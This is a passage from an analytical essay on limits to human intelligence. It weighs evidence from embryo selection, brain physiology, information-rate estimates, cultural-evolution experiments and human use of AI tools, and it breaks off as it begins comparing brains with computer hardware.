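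This is strong evidence that the genes in a wild or unselected population can produce traits outside the range found there, but it is weaker evidence about how far intelligence could rise. The maize figure measures the distance between two lines that moved in opposite directions, so the high-oil line alone moved less than 32 standard deviations from its starting point. Egg laying also shows that a trait can approach a physical limit, since a hen needs about a day to form an egg. These records measure oil and eggs, not the general health of the plants or birds, so they don't show whether large gains in intelligence would have harmful side effects.

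### Predicting differences between siblings

Raising human ability genetically would require knowing which variants affect it. Researchers compare the DNA and test scores of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate the effect of each variant. A person's polygenic score is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the number of copies of that variant the person carries.

Polygenic scores can mislead in comparisons of people from different families. Parents who pass on certain variants may also provide more books or live near better schools, so the score reflects the advantages of the home as well as the effects of the genes. Siblings share a home, so comparing them is a cleaner test, as it was for the Norwegian brothers. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, notes that a score for years of education explained about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about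 5 percent among siblings.

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* put the within-family accuracy of the polygenic scores then available for IQ at 4.9 percent. Sibling data suggested that even a perfect score built from common variants would reach only 14 percent.

A commercial score now exceeds that supposed maximum. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, built the score with data from about 500,000 people and tested it on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. It explained about 19 percent of the variance in ability between siblings, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Nucleus adjusted this figure for the unreliability of the Biobank's short reasoning test, and the adjustment probably accounts for part of the increase. Adjusting makes sense for estimating ability rather than performance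 on one day, but a brief verbal and numerical test still doesn't fully measure intelligence.

Hsu predicted in 2014 that a score explaining 60 or 70 percent of the variance would probably need data from about a million people and might arrive within a decade. Prediction has improved greatly since then but remains far from that level.

### What choosing among embryos could add

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and parents can have a laboratory read their DNA before choosing which to implant. The expected gain from choosing the one with the highest score, compared with choosing at random, is

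gain = 15 × √(share of variance explained) × √0.5 × lead of the best embryo

The 15 converts the result into IQ points. The √0.5 appears because the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population. The lead is the number of standard deviations by which the best of several random draws exceeds the average, which is 1.54 for ten draws. If a score explains 10 percent of the variance, the gain is 15 × 0.316 × 0.707 × 1.54, or about 5 points.

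More embryos help less and less:

| Embryos to choose from | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 |

The Infinitesimal points out that even ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number for one couple. More accurate scores also bring diminishing returns, because the gain rises with the square root of the variance explained. *Embryo selection*, an online cost-benefit analysis, calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 9 points if the score captured all the effects of common variants on existing tests, or about 33 percent of the variance.

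Companies already sell embryo screening. Herasight screens for disease risks and for traits that include IQ, as Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. In September 2026 Nucleus advertised a difference of 14 IQ points, but that is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The company estimates that the highest-scoring embryo would be about 7 points above an average one, and the formula gives the same figure for a score that explains 19 percent of the variance. A 2019 study in the journal Cell estimated about 3 points for ten embryos, according to Freedom Bunker.

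In the figures Hsu reproduces, the IQs of siblings raised together correlate at 0.47, so siblings typically differ from their family's average by about 11 points, and the score predicts only a small part of that difference. On these numbers, even with an average gain of 7 points, the embryo with the highest score would grow into a less able adult than a randomly chosen sibling about three times in ten.

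In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that screening embryos with polygenic scores was unproven and advised against its clinical use. In September 2026, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the fertility start-up Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal, and it still offered predictions of intelligence in December 2026, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

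The effect on a population depends on how many parents take part. If one child in 50 came from such a choice, a gain of 7 points each would raise the average by 0.14 points. If every child did, the average would rise by about 7 points a generation, or a little over 2 points a decade, slower than the Flynn effect's usual rate. A rise of 32 standard deviations at that pace would take almost 70 generations, or about 2,000 years, even if the scores stayed accurate.

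Any gain also arrives late. A child from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 will be born in 2027 and will not finish university until the late 2040s.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, similarly expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger ones possible over several generations. Editing many genes at once could avoid the limits of choosing among a couple's own embryos, but it "may be quite a few years away", according to an interview in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

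Shulman and Bostrom thought eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could allow much larger changes. Laboratories could take stem cells from a chosen embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, create new embryos and choose again, completing several generations of selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. With each round, errors in the scores would build up and the embryos would differ more from any population in which researchers had tested the predictions. The resulting children would still need about twenty years to reach adulthood.

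## Measurements of the brain's size, speed and energy use

Even if choosing embryos could produce people with unusual combinations of genes, they would still think with neurons. The forecasting argument's second premise is that the brain's design limits how far better environments can raise ability. In *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), the journalist Douglas Fox examined the ways a brain could become more powerful and found that each has a physical drawback. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski told him, "If you want to improve one thing, you screw up something else."

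### Size and birth

An adult human brain has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, roughly three times that of a chimpanzee's. A larger brain needs a larger skull, and a baby's head already has to pass through a pelvis shaped for walking upright. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, nevertheless doubts that birth limits brain size, because a larger adult brain would not require brain growth before birth to change radically. However, a larger brain would slow reproduction, since primates with larger brains tend to bear one child at a time, mature later and have longer generations.

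Brain volume alone is a poor guide to ability. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are no smarter. The number of neurons seems to matter more, and primates have unusually many for their brain size because most of their neurons stay small as brains get bigger. In rodents, neurons grow with the brain, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, according to Scientific American.

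*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with the mass expected for its number of neurons. Nothing in these scaling rules suggests that growth had to stop at the present size.

### Energy

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared the glucose that brains use in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. Between the mouse and the human, brain mass grows about 3,600-fold and the number of neurons about 1,200-fold. Yet glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent across the six species, with no trend towards larger or smaller brains. The cost of a brain is therefore easy to estimate:

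kilocalories a day = 6 × billions of neurons

The human brain's 86 billion neurons use an estimated 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. Herculano-Houzel's figures for oxygen use imply about 18 watts, and Hofman estimates 15, so the usual figure of 20 watts is reasonable. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy.

Someone with twice as many neurons would need another 516 kilocalories a day. Finding that much extra food would be a serious burden for a wild ape. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and large bodies, and may already spend eight hours a day finding food. Herculano-Houzel thinks human ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes more of the calories in food available.

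*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes this. Her model used ten living primate species that eat mostly plants to estimate how many calories early humans could gather in an hour, so it left out any extra meat and fat in the human diet.

Whichever account is right, food no longer limits brain size in rich countries, where 516 kilocalories is a modest meal. Hofman also cites calculations that heat and blood supply alone would not limit the brain until it reached at least ten times its present size. The brain's 20-watt power use therefore reflects how much food our ancestors could get, and a brain made of neurons could use much more power.

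### Firing rates and signal speed

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that cells carrying signals out of the eye can average 50 pulses a second under strong stimulation, but a typical neuron in the cortex averages only a few. Hofman cites an estimate, based on the sizes of nerve fibres and the energy they use, that neurons in the cortex can sustain an average of 7 pulses a second, give or take 2.

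The restriction applies to the average firing rate because pulses use a lot of energy. Communication takes about four-fifths of the cortex's energy. Some neurons can therefore fire quickly only if most of the others fire rarely. If a tenth of the neurons fired 50 times a second, the rest could average only about 2 pulses a second before the total passed the limit.

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, the figure that Ishikawa (2025) gives in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks*. In the cortex, the fastest fibres carry a signal from one side to the other in 1 to 5 milliseconds. Thicker fibres are faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 percent. Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of width:

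speed = constant × √width

A nerve fibre without insulation would have to be four times as wide to carry signals twice as fast. It would then use four times the energy and, because its cross-section grows with the square of its width, take up sixteen times the space. Myelin, a fatty insulation, makes signals faster and reduces the energy they use, but it also takes up space.

Larger animals have only a few very fast fibres. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes evidence that these fibres may keep distant brain regions synchronised. Mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One proposed reason is that all mammals have much the same muscle proteins, so commands must reach the muscles within similar times. If so, a brain with a much faster rhythm would be out of sync with its body.

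### Wiring

Every added neuron needs connections. If each of U units had its own fibre to every other unit, the number of fibres, C, would be

C = U × (U − 1)

Linking every unit to every other with a fibre in each direction would take 90 fibres for ten units and 380 for twenty. No large brain is wired so completely, but wiring takes up a growing share of the space as brains get larger. Hofman reports that white matter, which consists of long-distance fibres, makes up 9 percent of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35 percent in humans. Across monkeys, apes and humans, grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections, grows almost in proportion to brain volume, while white matter grows with volume to the power of 1.24. Doubling a brain's volume therefore multiplies its white matter by about 2.4. In a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, wiring would fill half the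 space.

Brains save wiring by grouping neurons into modules with many internal connections and few external ones. Hofman estimates that each module in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can usually get between any two modules in about two steps. The left and right halves of the brain also specialise, which reduces the traffic between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that such specialisation helps brains cope with their size and isn't evidence of greater intelligence.

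### Noise in small neurons

Thinner fibres would save space but become unreliable. Pulses depend on ion channels, protein valves in the cell's membrane that let charged particles through. Heat alone can open or close a channel. A stiffer channel would resist this but take more energy to operate, so neurons use loose channels and rely on having many of them.

Suppose a stretch of fibre has 100 channels, each open half the time at random. The number open at any moment typically varies by about 10 percent around its average, compared with 20 percent if there are only 25 channels. In a very thin fibre, one channel that opens by accident can set off a false pulse, which the neuron didn't send. Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that the brain's smallest fibres probably produce about six false pulses a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

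Cell bodies have a similar problem. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* calculates that compartments narrower than 5 micrometres would fire more than 10 times a second with no input and would lack room for the mitochondria that supply their energy.

The minimum width of a nerve fibre is uncertain and may be below Laughlin's range of 150 to 200 nanometres. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* cites work by Faisal and colleagues that puts the lower limit for reliable signals at 80 to 100 nanometres. Fibres of half the width would need a quarter of the space, but by the square-root rule they would carry signals about 30 percent more slowly.

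### The largest useful brain

Hofman used the growth rates of grey and white matter to estimate the brain size at which processing capacity is greatest. As brains get larger, the cortex and its wiring eventually grow so fast that they leave less room for the structures beneath them. The volume left for those structures peaks when the whole brain reaches about 3,500 cubic centimetres, which Hofman takes as the size with the greatest processing capacity. It falls to zero at about 8,750 cubic centimetres.

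He describes two other models. In one, the area through which fibres enter the folds of the cortex is largest at a brain volume of about 2,800 cubic centimetres. The other, by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, is based on the trade-off between the number of connections and signal speed. In that model, the best volume is about twice the present one, and the human brain performs 20 to 30 percent below the optimum.

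In all three models, the best brain is at least twice as large as ours, so none of them puts present humans at the maximum. The models are also rough, since they assume that a much larger brain would keep the same design, and the space left beneath the cortex is an odd measure of intelligence. Hofman nonetheless concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. The modest gain in Cochrane's model gives him some support, but nobody knows how much better a person would reason with a third more processing capacity.

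The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth gave Scientific American another reason to think that brains have little room left to improve. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have very different brains, but their circuits for vision, smell and navigation share the same basic arrangement. A solution that evolved in separate lineages is probably a good one. But these lineages all evolved it using the same kind of cell and under similar pressure to save energy, so the similarity is weak evidence of what a brain with more food and a longer childhood could do.

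Laughlin himself expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit, which fits the measurements better. Natural selection stops enlarging a brain once the extra food, longer childhood and other disadvantages outweigh the benefit to survival and reproduction. The measurements show that enlarging a brain of this design requires a lot of extra resources. The stopping point could still be well below the greatest intelligence that neurons can support, and it would shift if food became easier to get.

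### Brain volume and test scores

People with larger brains score only slightly higher on intelligence tests, so size is not decisive. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that volume is associated with about 6 percent (0.24²) of the variance in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average, and many people with smaller brains would score higher.

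Brains have also grown in recent generations. Charles DeCarli and colleagues (2024) examined brain scans of 3,226 people in the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in Massachusetts since 1948. The space inside the skull averaged 1,234 millilitres in people born in the 1930s and 1,321 in those born in the 1970s, an increase of 7 percent.

This growth could explain only a small part of the Flynn effect. If the standard deviation of brain volume is about 120 millilitres, the increase of 87 millilitres predicts a gain of

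(87 ÷ 120) × 0.24 × 15 = 2.6 IQ points

At the usual rate, scores would have risen by 12 points over those four decades. Even the 2.6-point estimate relies on the assumption that volume itself raises scores, but good health in childhood could produce both larger brains and higher scores. The finding still weakens the idea that human minds depend on a brain of fixed size. Genes change little in forty years, so better conditions in early life probably made brains larger.

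Efficient connections may matter more to intelligence than brain volume. Scientific American describes brain-scan studies in which people with shorter routes between brain areas had higher IQs. In another study, of 29 healthy people, those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory. These findings are correlations, and the second sample is small, but they fit Roth's comparison of species, in which only the number of cortical neurons and the speed of their activity correlated closely with intelligence.

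### Working memory

*Artificial Stupidity* cites George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, give or take two. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the number is closer to four when people cannot rehearse the items or group them.

Four items can contain very different amounts of information. Someone who sees the digits 1, 9, 1, 4, 1, 9, 4, 5 may have to remember eight items, or only two if they recognise the years 1914 and 1945. Training can therefore greatly increase how much information people can work with, even if the number of items stays the same. Memory champions also imagine placing items along a walk through a familiar place, and one memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes.

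### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The estimate counts only choices that affect the result of a task, so for typing it includes which key someone presses but not how hard they press it.

An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. With five characters to a word, the rate is

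2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Each character counts as only one bit because English is predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits, but a reader who sees "q" already expects "u". Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. In a study of 168,000 people that The New York Times (2024) describes, the average typing speed was 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

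Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other tasks:

| Task | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits, world record | 5 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft, professional | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a pack of cards, world record | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The rates differ tenfold, so "10 bits a second" is only a rough figure, but it is tiny compared with what the senses take in. Each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second. Together they can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, of which people act on roughly one in every 100 million.

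In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argued that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because information enters the mind at about the same rate. The Rubik's cube is a good example because the player studies it before making a move. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion identified one in 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits a second.

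Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and help them recover from a stumble. Including them would give a far higher rate, though he accepts the low figure for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. It assumes 14 joint groups with 10 positions each, measured 10 times a second:

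14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465

This estimate treats every joint position as equally likely and independent of the others, much like assuming that every letter on a keyboard is equally likely to be typed. Knees and hips move together, and a joint is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so the true figure must be lower. Sauerbrei's point still holds because balancing needs constant small corrections that no measurement of typing would include.

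The measured rate also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second measured by its sounds and about 13 measured by its words. Jiang adds that all such figures come from observable behaviour, so they don't show whether the brain processes plans or meanings faster internally.

Zheng and Meister doubt that people absorb much more unconsciously. They cite experiments in which the visual cortex of kittens partly reorganised after they grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. Narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. This kind of unconscious learning therefore needs little information, but the example doesn't rule out other kinds that need more.

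If Zheng and Meister are right that people take in about 10 bits a second, the brain can store far more than anyone could learn in a lifetime. At that rate, a person who took in information day and night for 100 years would collect less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections can hold at most about 50 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. Redundancy or inefficient storage may use up much of that capacity, but the gap is so large that it is hard to argue that people stop learning because their brains are full.

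A shortage of neurons doesn't explain the slow rate either. A single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. The prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons, and Meister says there is no useful theory of why it needs so many. The rate seems to be slow because people pursue one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining many at once would be a great advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that this limit began with early animals, which only had to choose one path because they could move in only one direction at a time. Nobody knows what causes the limit in the brain, so it isn't clear that a larger brain would remove it.

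The rate also does not measure the quality of thought. A ten-page mathematical proof might have 30,000 characters and so contain about 30,000 bits. At 10 bits a second, a typist could copy it in 50 minutes. If a mathematician spent 2,000 hours finding the proof, her rate by the same method would be about 0.004 bits a second, even though finding the proof was much harder than copying it.

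## Studies of culture, tools and groups

A mathematician who spends 2,000 hours on a proof uses a number system, algebra and theorems that other people worked out over centuries. Measurements of a single brain don't include this inherited knowledge. Some researchers object to the idea of a human ceiling set by the brain, because what people can do depends largely on what their society has learned and how well it passes that on.

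### Cumulative culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has developed this objection furthest. He studies cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up over generations until they are too complex for any one person to have invented. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that human achievements come from sharing information across networks and generations rather than from innate brainpower. They call such a network a collective brain. For example, many societies once counted "one, two, three, many". Primary school children who have learned fractions and decimals can now solve problems that the cleverest people in those societies could not have solved.

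The fossil record gives the argument some support. Human skulls apparently stopped getting larger at least 200,000 years ago, long before farming, writing or science, so larger brains cannot explain those advances. Henrich and Muthukrishna estimate that the human brain gained 56 billion neurons over about 2 million years, and they think natural selection favoured this growth because it helped people learn from others. The brain could still limit culture by limiting how much each person can learn.

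They also consider the Flynn effect a product of the collective brain. In rural American towns, IQ scores rose sharply early in the twentieth century, as roads, railways and schools connected the towns to the rest of the country. Because the schools arrived along with the roads, we can't tell from this how much contact with more people contributed.

Henrich's mathematical model, published in 2004, explains why the size of a group might matter. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the best maker of some tool, such as a bow. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of those. With the pattern of copying errors that Henrich chose,

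change in skill per generation = β × (0.577 + ln N) − α

N is the number of learners, α is how far the most likely copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. If α is five times β, a group of about 83 people is just large enough to keep the skill. A smaller group gradually loses it, and a larger one improves on it. A harder skill, with α seven times β, needs about 616 people. Each doubling of the group adds 0.69β, so each additional person helps less than the one before.

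Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 11,000 years ago. He argued that the smaller, isolated population then lost spears, boomerangs and complex bone tools. Archaeologists dispute this account, and one review points out that the Tasmanians later made more complex things, including canoes.

Comparisons of other societies give mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) that, among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. An earlier study found no such relationship among 34 hunter-gatherer groups.

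### Experiments with small and large groups

Laboratory experiments can vary the number of teachers while keeping everything else the same. Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues summarise two such experiments, which they first published in 2014, in *Data from: Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2021). In one, volunteers with no experience of an image-editing program tried to reproduce a complicated picture, then left instructions for the next "generation" of volunteers. Some learners could consult one predecessor and others five. Over ten generations, performance improved steadily among learners with five teachers but did not improve among those with one.

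The other experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined faster among learners who had one teacher than among those who had five. By the last generation of both experiments, every participant with five teachers outperformed every participant with one.

Henrich and Muthukrishna conclude that the collective brain outweighs any differences between individual brains. That conclusion is too strong, because the volunteers had only a short time to learn one unfamiliar task, and good instructions matter most in those conditions. The result does show that the best performer in a poorly connected group can do worse than the worst performer in a well-connected one, even when there is no reason to think their brains differ.

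Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave 80 students 12 minutes each to work on a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle without a picture of the finished scene. They arranged the students in ten chains of four generations. In half the chains each student saw one predecessor's unfinished puzzle, and in the other half each saw three. The average number of connected pieces rose over the generations only in the chains with three. Those students could combine sections that different people had completed, which is much easier with a jigsaw than with a fishing net.

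In a larger experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After 15 rounds, only the groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten the designs in the training video, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that the larger groups had done worse.

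*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports a negative effect of group size in an experiment with 543 students. Each student looked at the previous generation's paper planes, then built one to fly as far as possible. In a separate condition, students worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

| What each student saw | Change in flight distance from the first plane or generation to the eighth |
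|---|---|
| Only their own previous plane | +1.38 metres |
| One other person's plane | +1.21 metres |
| Two people's planes | +0.22 metres |
| Four people's planes | −0.23 metres |

Students who saw four planes had better models to copy, but copied them less accurately. Fay and colleagues suspect that the students ran out of working memory, since they had to remember each plane's flight distance and how to fold it. *Children's use of social information from multiple models* (Wilks, Atkinson and Caldwell, 2022) supports this explanation. Children aged 5 to 10 watched two people search a grid for rewards, and the youngest could not make full use of both searches when they had to remember the results or transfer them to another grid.

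Having more teachers helps when learners can pick out the best one or easily combine what several know. Too much contact between group members can do harm, because everyone may settle on the same mediocre solution. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that groups produced more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time, and that large groups did best when they were only partly connected. The limits of a single brain still matter in a group, since each member has to understand what the others have found.

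### Go players after AlphaGo

The clearest case of experts improving after a long plateau comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and by the end of 2017 other superhuman programs were available. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo, a superhuman program released in 2019, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and gave each move a score:

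decision quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move)

If the program's choice would win 52 percent of the time and the player's choice 49 percent, the move scores 97.

Move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Novel moves, the first in each game to depart from every earlier game on record, improved by 1.11 points on average, and all other moves by 0.60 points. Before the programs appeared, a novel move was typically 0.61 points worse than other moves by the same player at the same stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points. The analysis adjusts for who was playing, so the gain is not simply due to more talented players arriving.

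The players had evidently learned something general about good play rather than just memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where players can no longer rely on memorised sequences because 99 percent of games are unique by move 21. Players even responded better when an opponent had just made a move that the program would not have chosen. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but nothing else in those two years seems likely to have caused such a change.

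This finding is relevant to the plateau in test scores. Professional Go players trained full time, competed for prizes and studied one another's games, yet their performance stayed almost flat for 66 years because they had run out of good ideas to copy, not because their brains had reached a limit. Go is a narrow skill, so the study doesn't show that general ability could rise in the same way. The players also remained weaker than the programs they learned from.

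### Deutsch's claim that people can explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Henrich. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. His argument builds on the theory of computation. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Deutsch thinks something similar is true of explanation. Once a mind can invent explanations, find their faults and improve them, it can in principle come to understand any subject. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers of their own.

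The argument is weakest where it moves from calculating to understanding. A clerk could work through a program by hand for years without knowing what it did, so being able to carry out every step does not guarantee understanding the whole. Deutsch's claim about explanation is a separate conjecture. Nobody has found a way to test it, but the history of mathematics gives it some support, since schoolchildren now understand ideas that once seemed beyond anyone.

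Even if Deutsch is right, his claim is about what people could eventually understand, whereas the forecasts are about what people and machines can do at a given speed and cost. Shin and colleagues had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each move. A player who examined one continuation a second would need about 2 hours and 47 minutes per move, and would run out of time long before finishing the game.

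As a more practical example, Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-driven project that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If each line has 30 characters, an expert typist at 120 words a minute would need more than 400 hours, or ten working weeks, just to type the result. A skilled programmer could understand any line of it. A team could finish sooner by dividing the work, but someone would have to pay and coordinate the team. A company choosing between the AI and a team would care about that expense and effort, whether or not human understanding has a final limit.

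### Whether devices weaken unaided ability

Go professionals learned from machines and then played better without them, but other people may let a device think for them and learn nothing. In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) argue that heavy use of calculators, search engines and chatbots prevents people from building the knowledge they need to reason.

Oakley and colleagues base part of their case on memory experiments. Recalling a fact reactivates some of the neurons that stored it. Those neurons then respond more easily for hours, which makes the fact easier to recall again. With practice, people can use what they know without conscious effort, and this frees working memory for harder problems. A student who remembers only that a chatbot can explain photosynthesis gets none of this practice. Oakley and colleagues also suggest that reaching for a phone straight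 after solving a problem disrupts how the brain selects which memories to keep. This claim is much less certain because they infer it from studies of mice and of people at rest.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised trial from 2023 in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without one, but 17 percent worse in a later unaided exam. A version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. The trial shows that students can fail to learn a topic when a machine does the exercises, but it covered only a few lessons and does not show that their general reasoning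 deteriorated.

Oakley and colleagues extend the argument to whole countries, claiming that devices and a move away from memorisation in schools helped cause the reverse Flynn effect. This conjecture is based mainly on timing, which fits only partly. Scores in Norway began to fall in the early 1990s, before smartphones and before most homes had the internet, though calculators were already common and might explain some of the loss in arithmetic. A better test would compare pupils whose schools introduced devices in different years, as researchers did with the reforms that lengthened schooling.

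People could also do as much in practice as before, or more, even if their test scores fell, because an IQ test measures what someone can do without a calculator, a library or colleagues. A generation that relied on devices might do worse on the test and still design better bridges, provided the devices worked and enough people could spot errors in the results.

### How far tools change the comparison

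Tools make it hard to say what "human level" means. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Their definition rules this out by limiting the human experts to the technology of 2010. They also considered a stricter definition, under which an AI would count as superintelligent only if adding a large group of people no longer improved its results. By that standard, a machine could far exceed any unaided person and still fall short if people could improve its results.

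Choosing 2010 means accepting much of Henrich's point. Human performance has no fixed level and can keep rising without any change in the brain. But the need to pass knowledge from person to person through speech, text and demonstration limits how fast it rises. A book of 600,000 characters, each carrying about one bit, takes four to six hours to read at the speeds Zheng and Meister collected. A thousand people who need what is in it must each spend those hours, whereas engineers can copy what one machine has learned directly to others.

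Genewein and colleagues report the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general ideas because they can exchange information only slowly. A machine that can take in far more may have less need to summarise. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human abstractions, though it is unclear whether that is enough.

Societies cope with the growing amount of knowledge by dividing it among specialists. Together, a country's citizens can then know far more than any one of them, but specialists retire, and the beginners who replace them need some knowledge that isn't in any manual. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe research which found that countries rarely succeed in a new industry unless they already have related ones, apparently because workers learn many skills only by practising alongside people who have them.

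## Calculations that compare brains with computer hardware

The forecasting argument's third premise is that machine hardware is free of the biological constraints on how fast people learn. An apprentice who works beside an expert for years, for example, learns through eyes, ears and a brain that nobody can speed up. People usually support this premise by comparing neurons with transistors, the tiny electronic switches on a chip.

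### Six quantities

| Quantity | Human brain | Computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | About 100 pulses a second in fast neurons | Billions of switches a second |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | Close to 300 million metres a second |
| Memory | At most about 50 terabytes | 384 gigabytes of fast memory on a leading chip |
| Power | About 20 watts | 320 watts for that memory alone |
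| Size | 1.4 litres, inside a skull | From one chip to a building full of them |
| Lifetime | One human life | A few years for a chip, no fixed limit for a program |

The hardware figures for memory and power come from rough numbers in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) for the fast memory that sits beside a processor. One stack of it holds 48 gigabytes and draws 40 watts, and NVIDIA's Rubin chip has eight stacks. Matching the brain's 50 terabytes would take about 130 such chips, whose memory would use as much power as 2,000 brains. The brain is very compact by this measure, but a person can't double its memory the way a company can double its hardware's, by buying another 130 chips.

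Signal speed affects how large a machine can be. A nerve signal takes 1 to 5 milliseconds to cross the cortex, and in that time light travels 300 to 1,500 kilometres. In principle, a computer the size of a country could send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain sends them from side to side. Real networks are slower because every junction delays messages, and Ma and Patterson identify these delays as a main obstacle to running large models quickly.

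### The estimate of 10,000 times human speed

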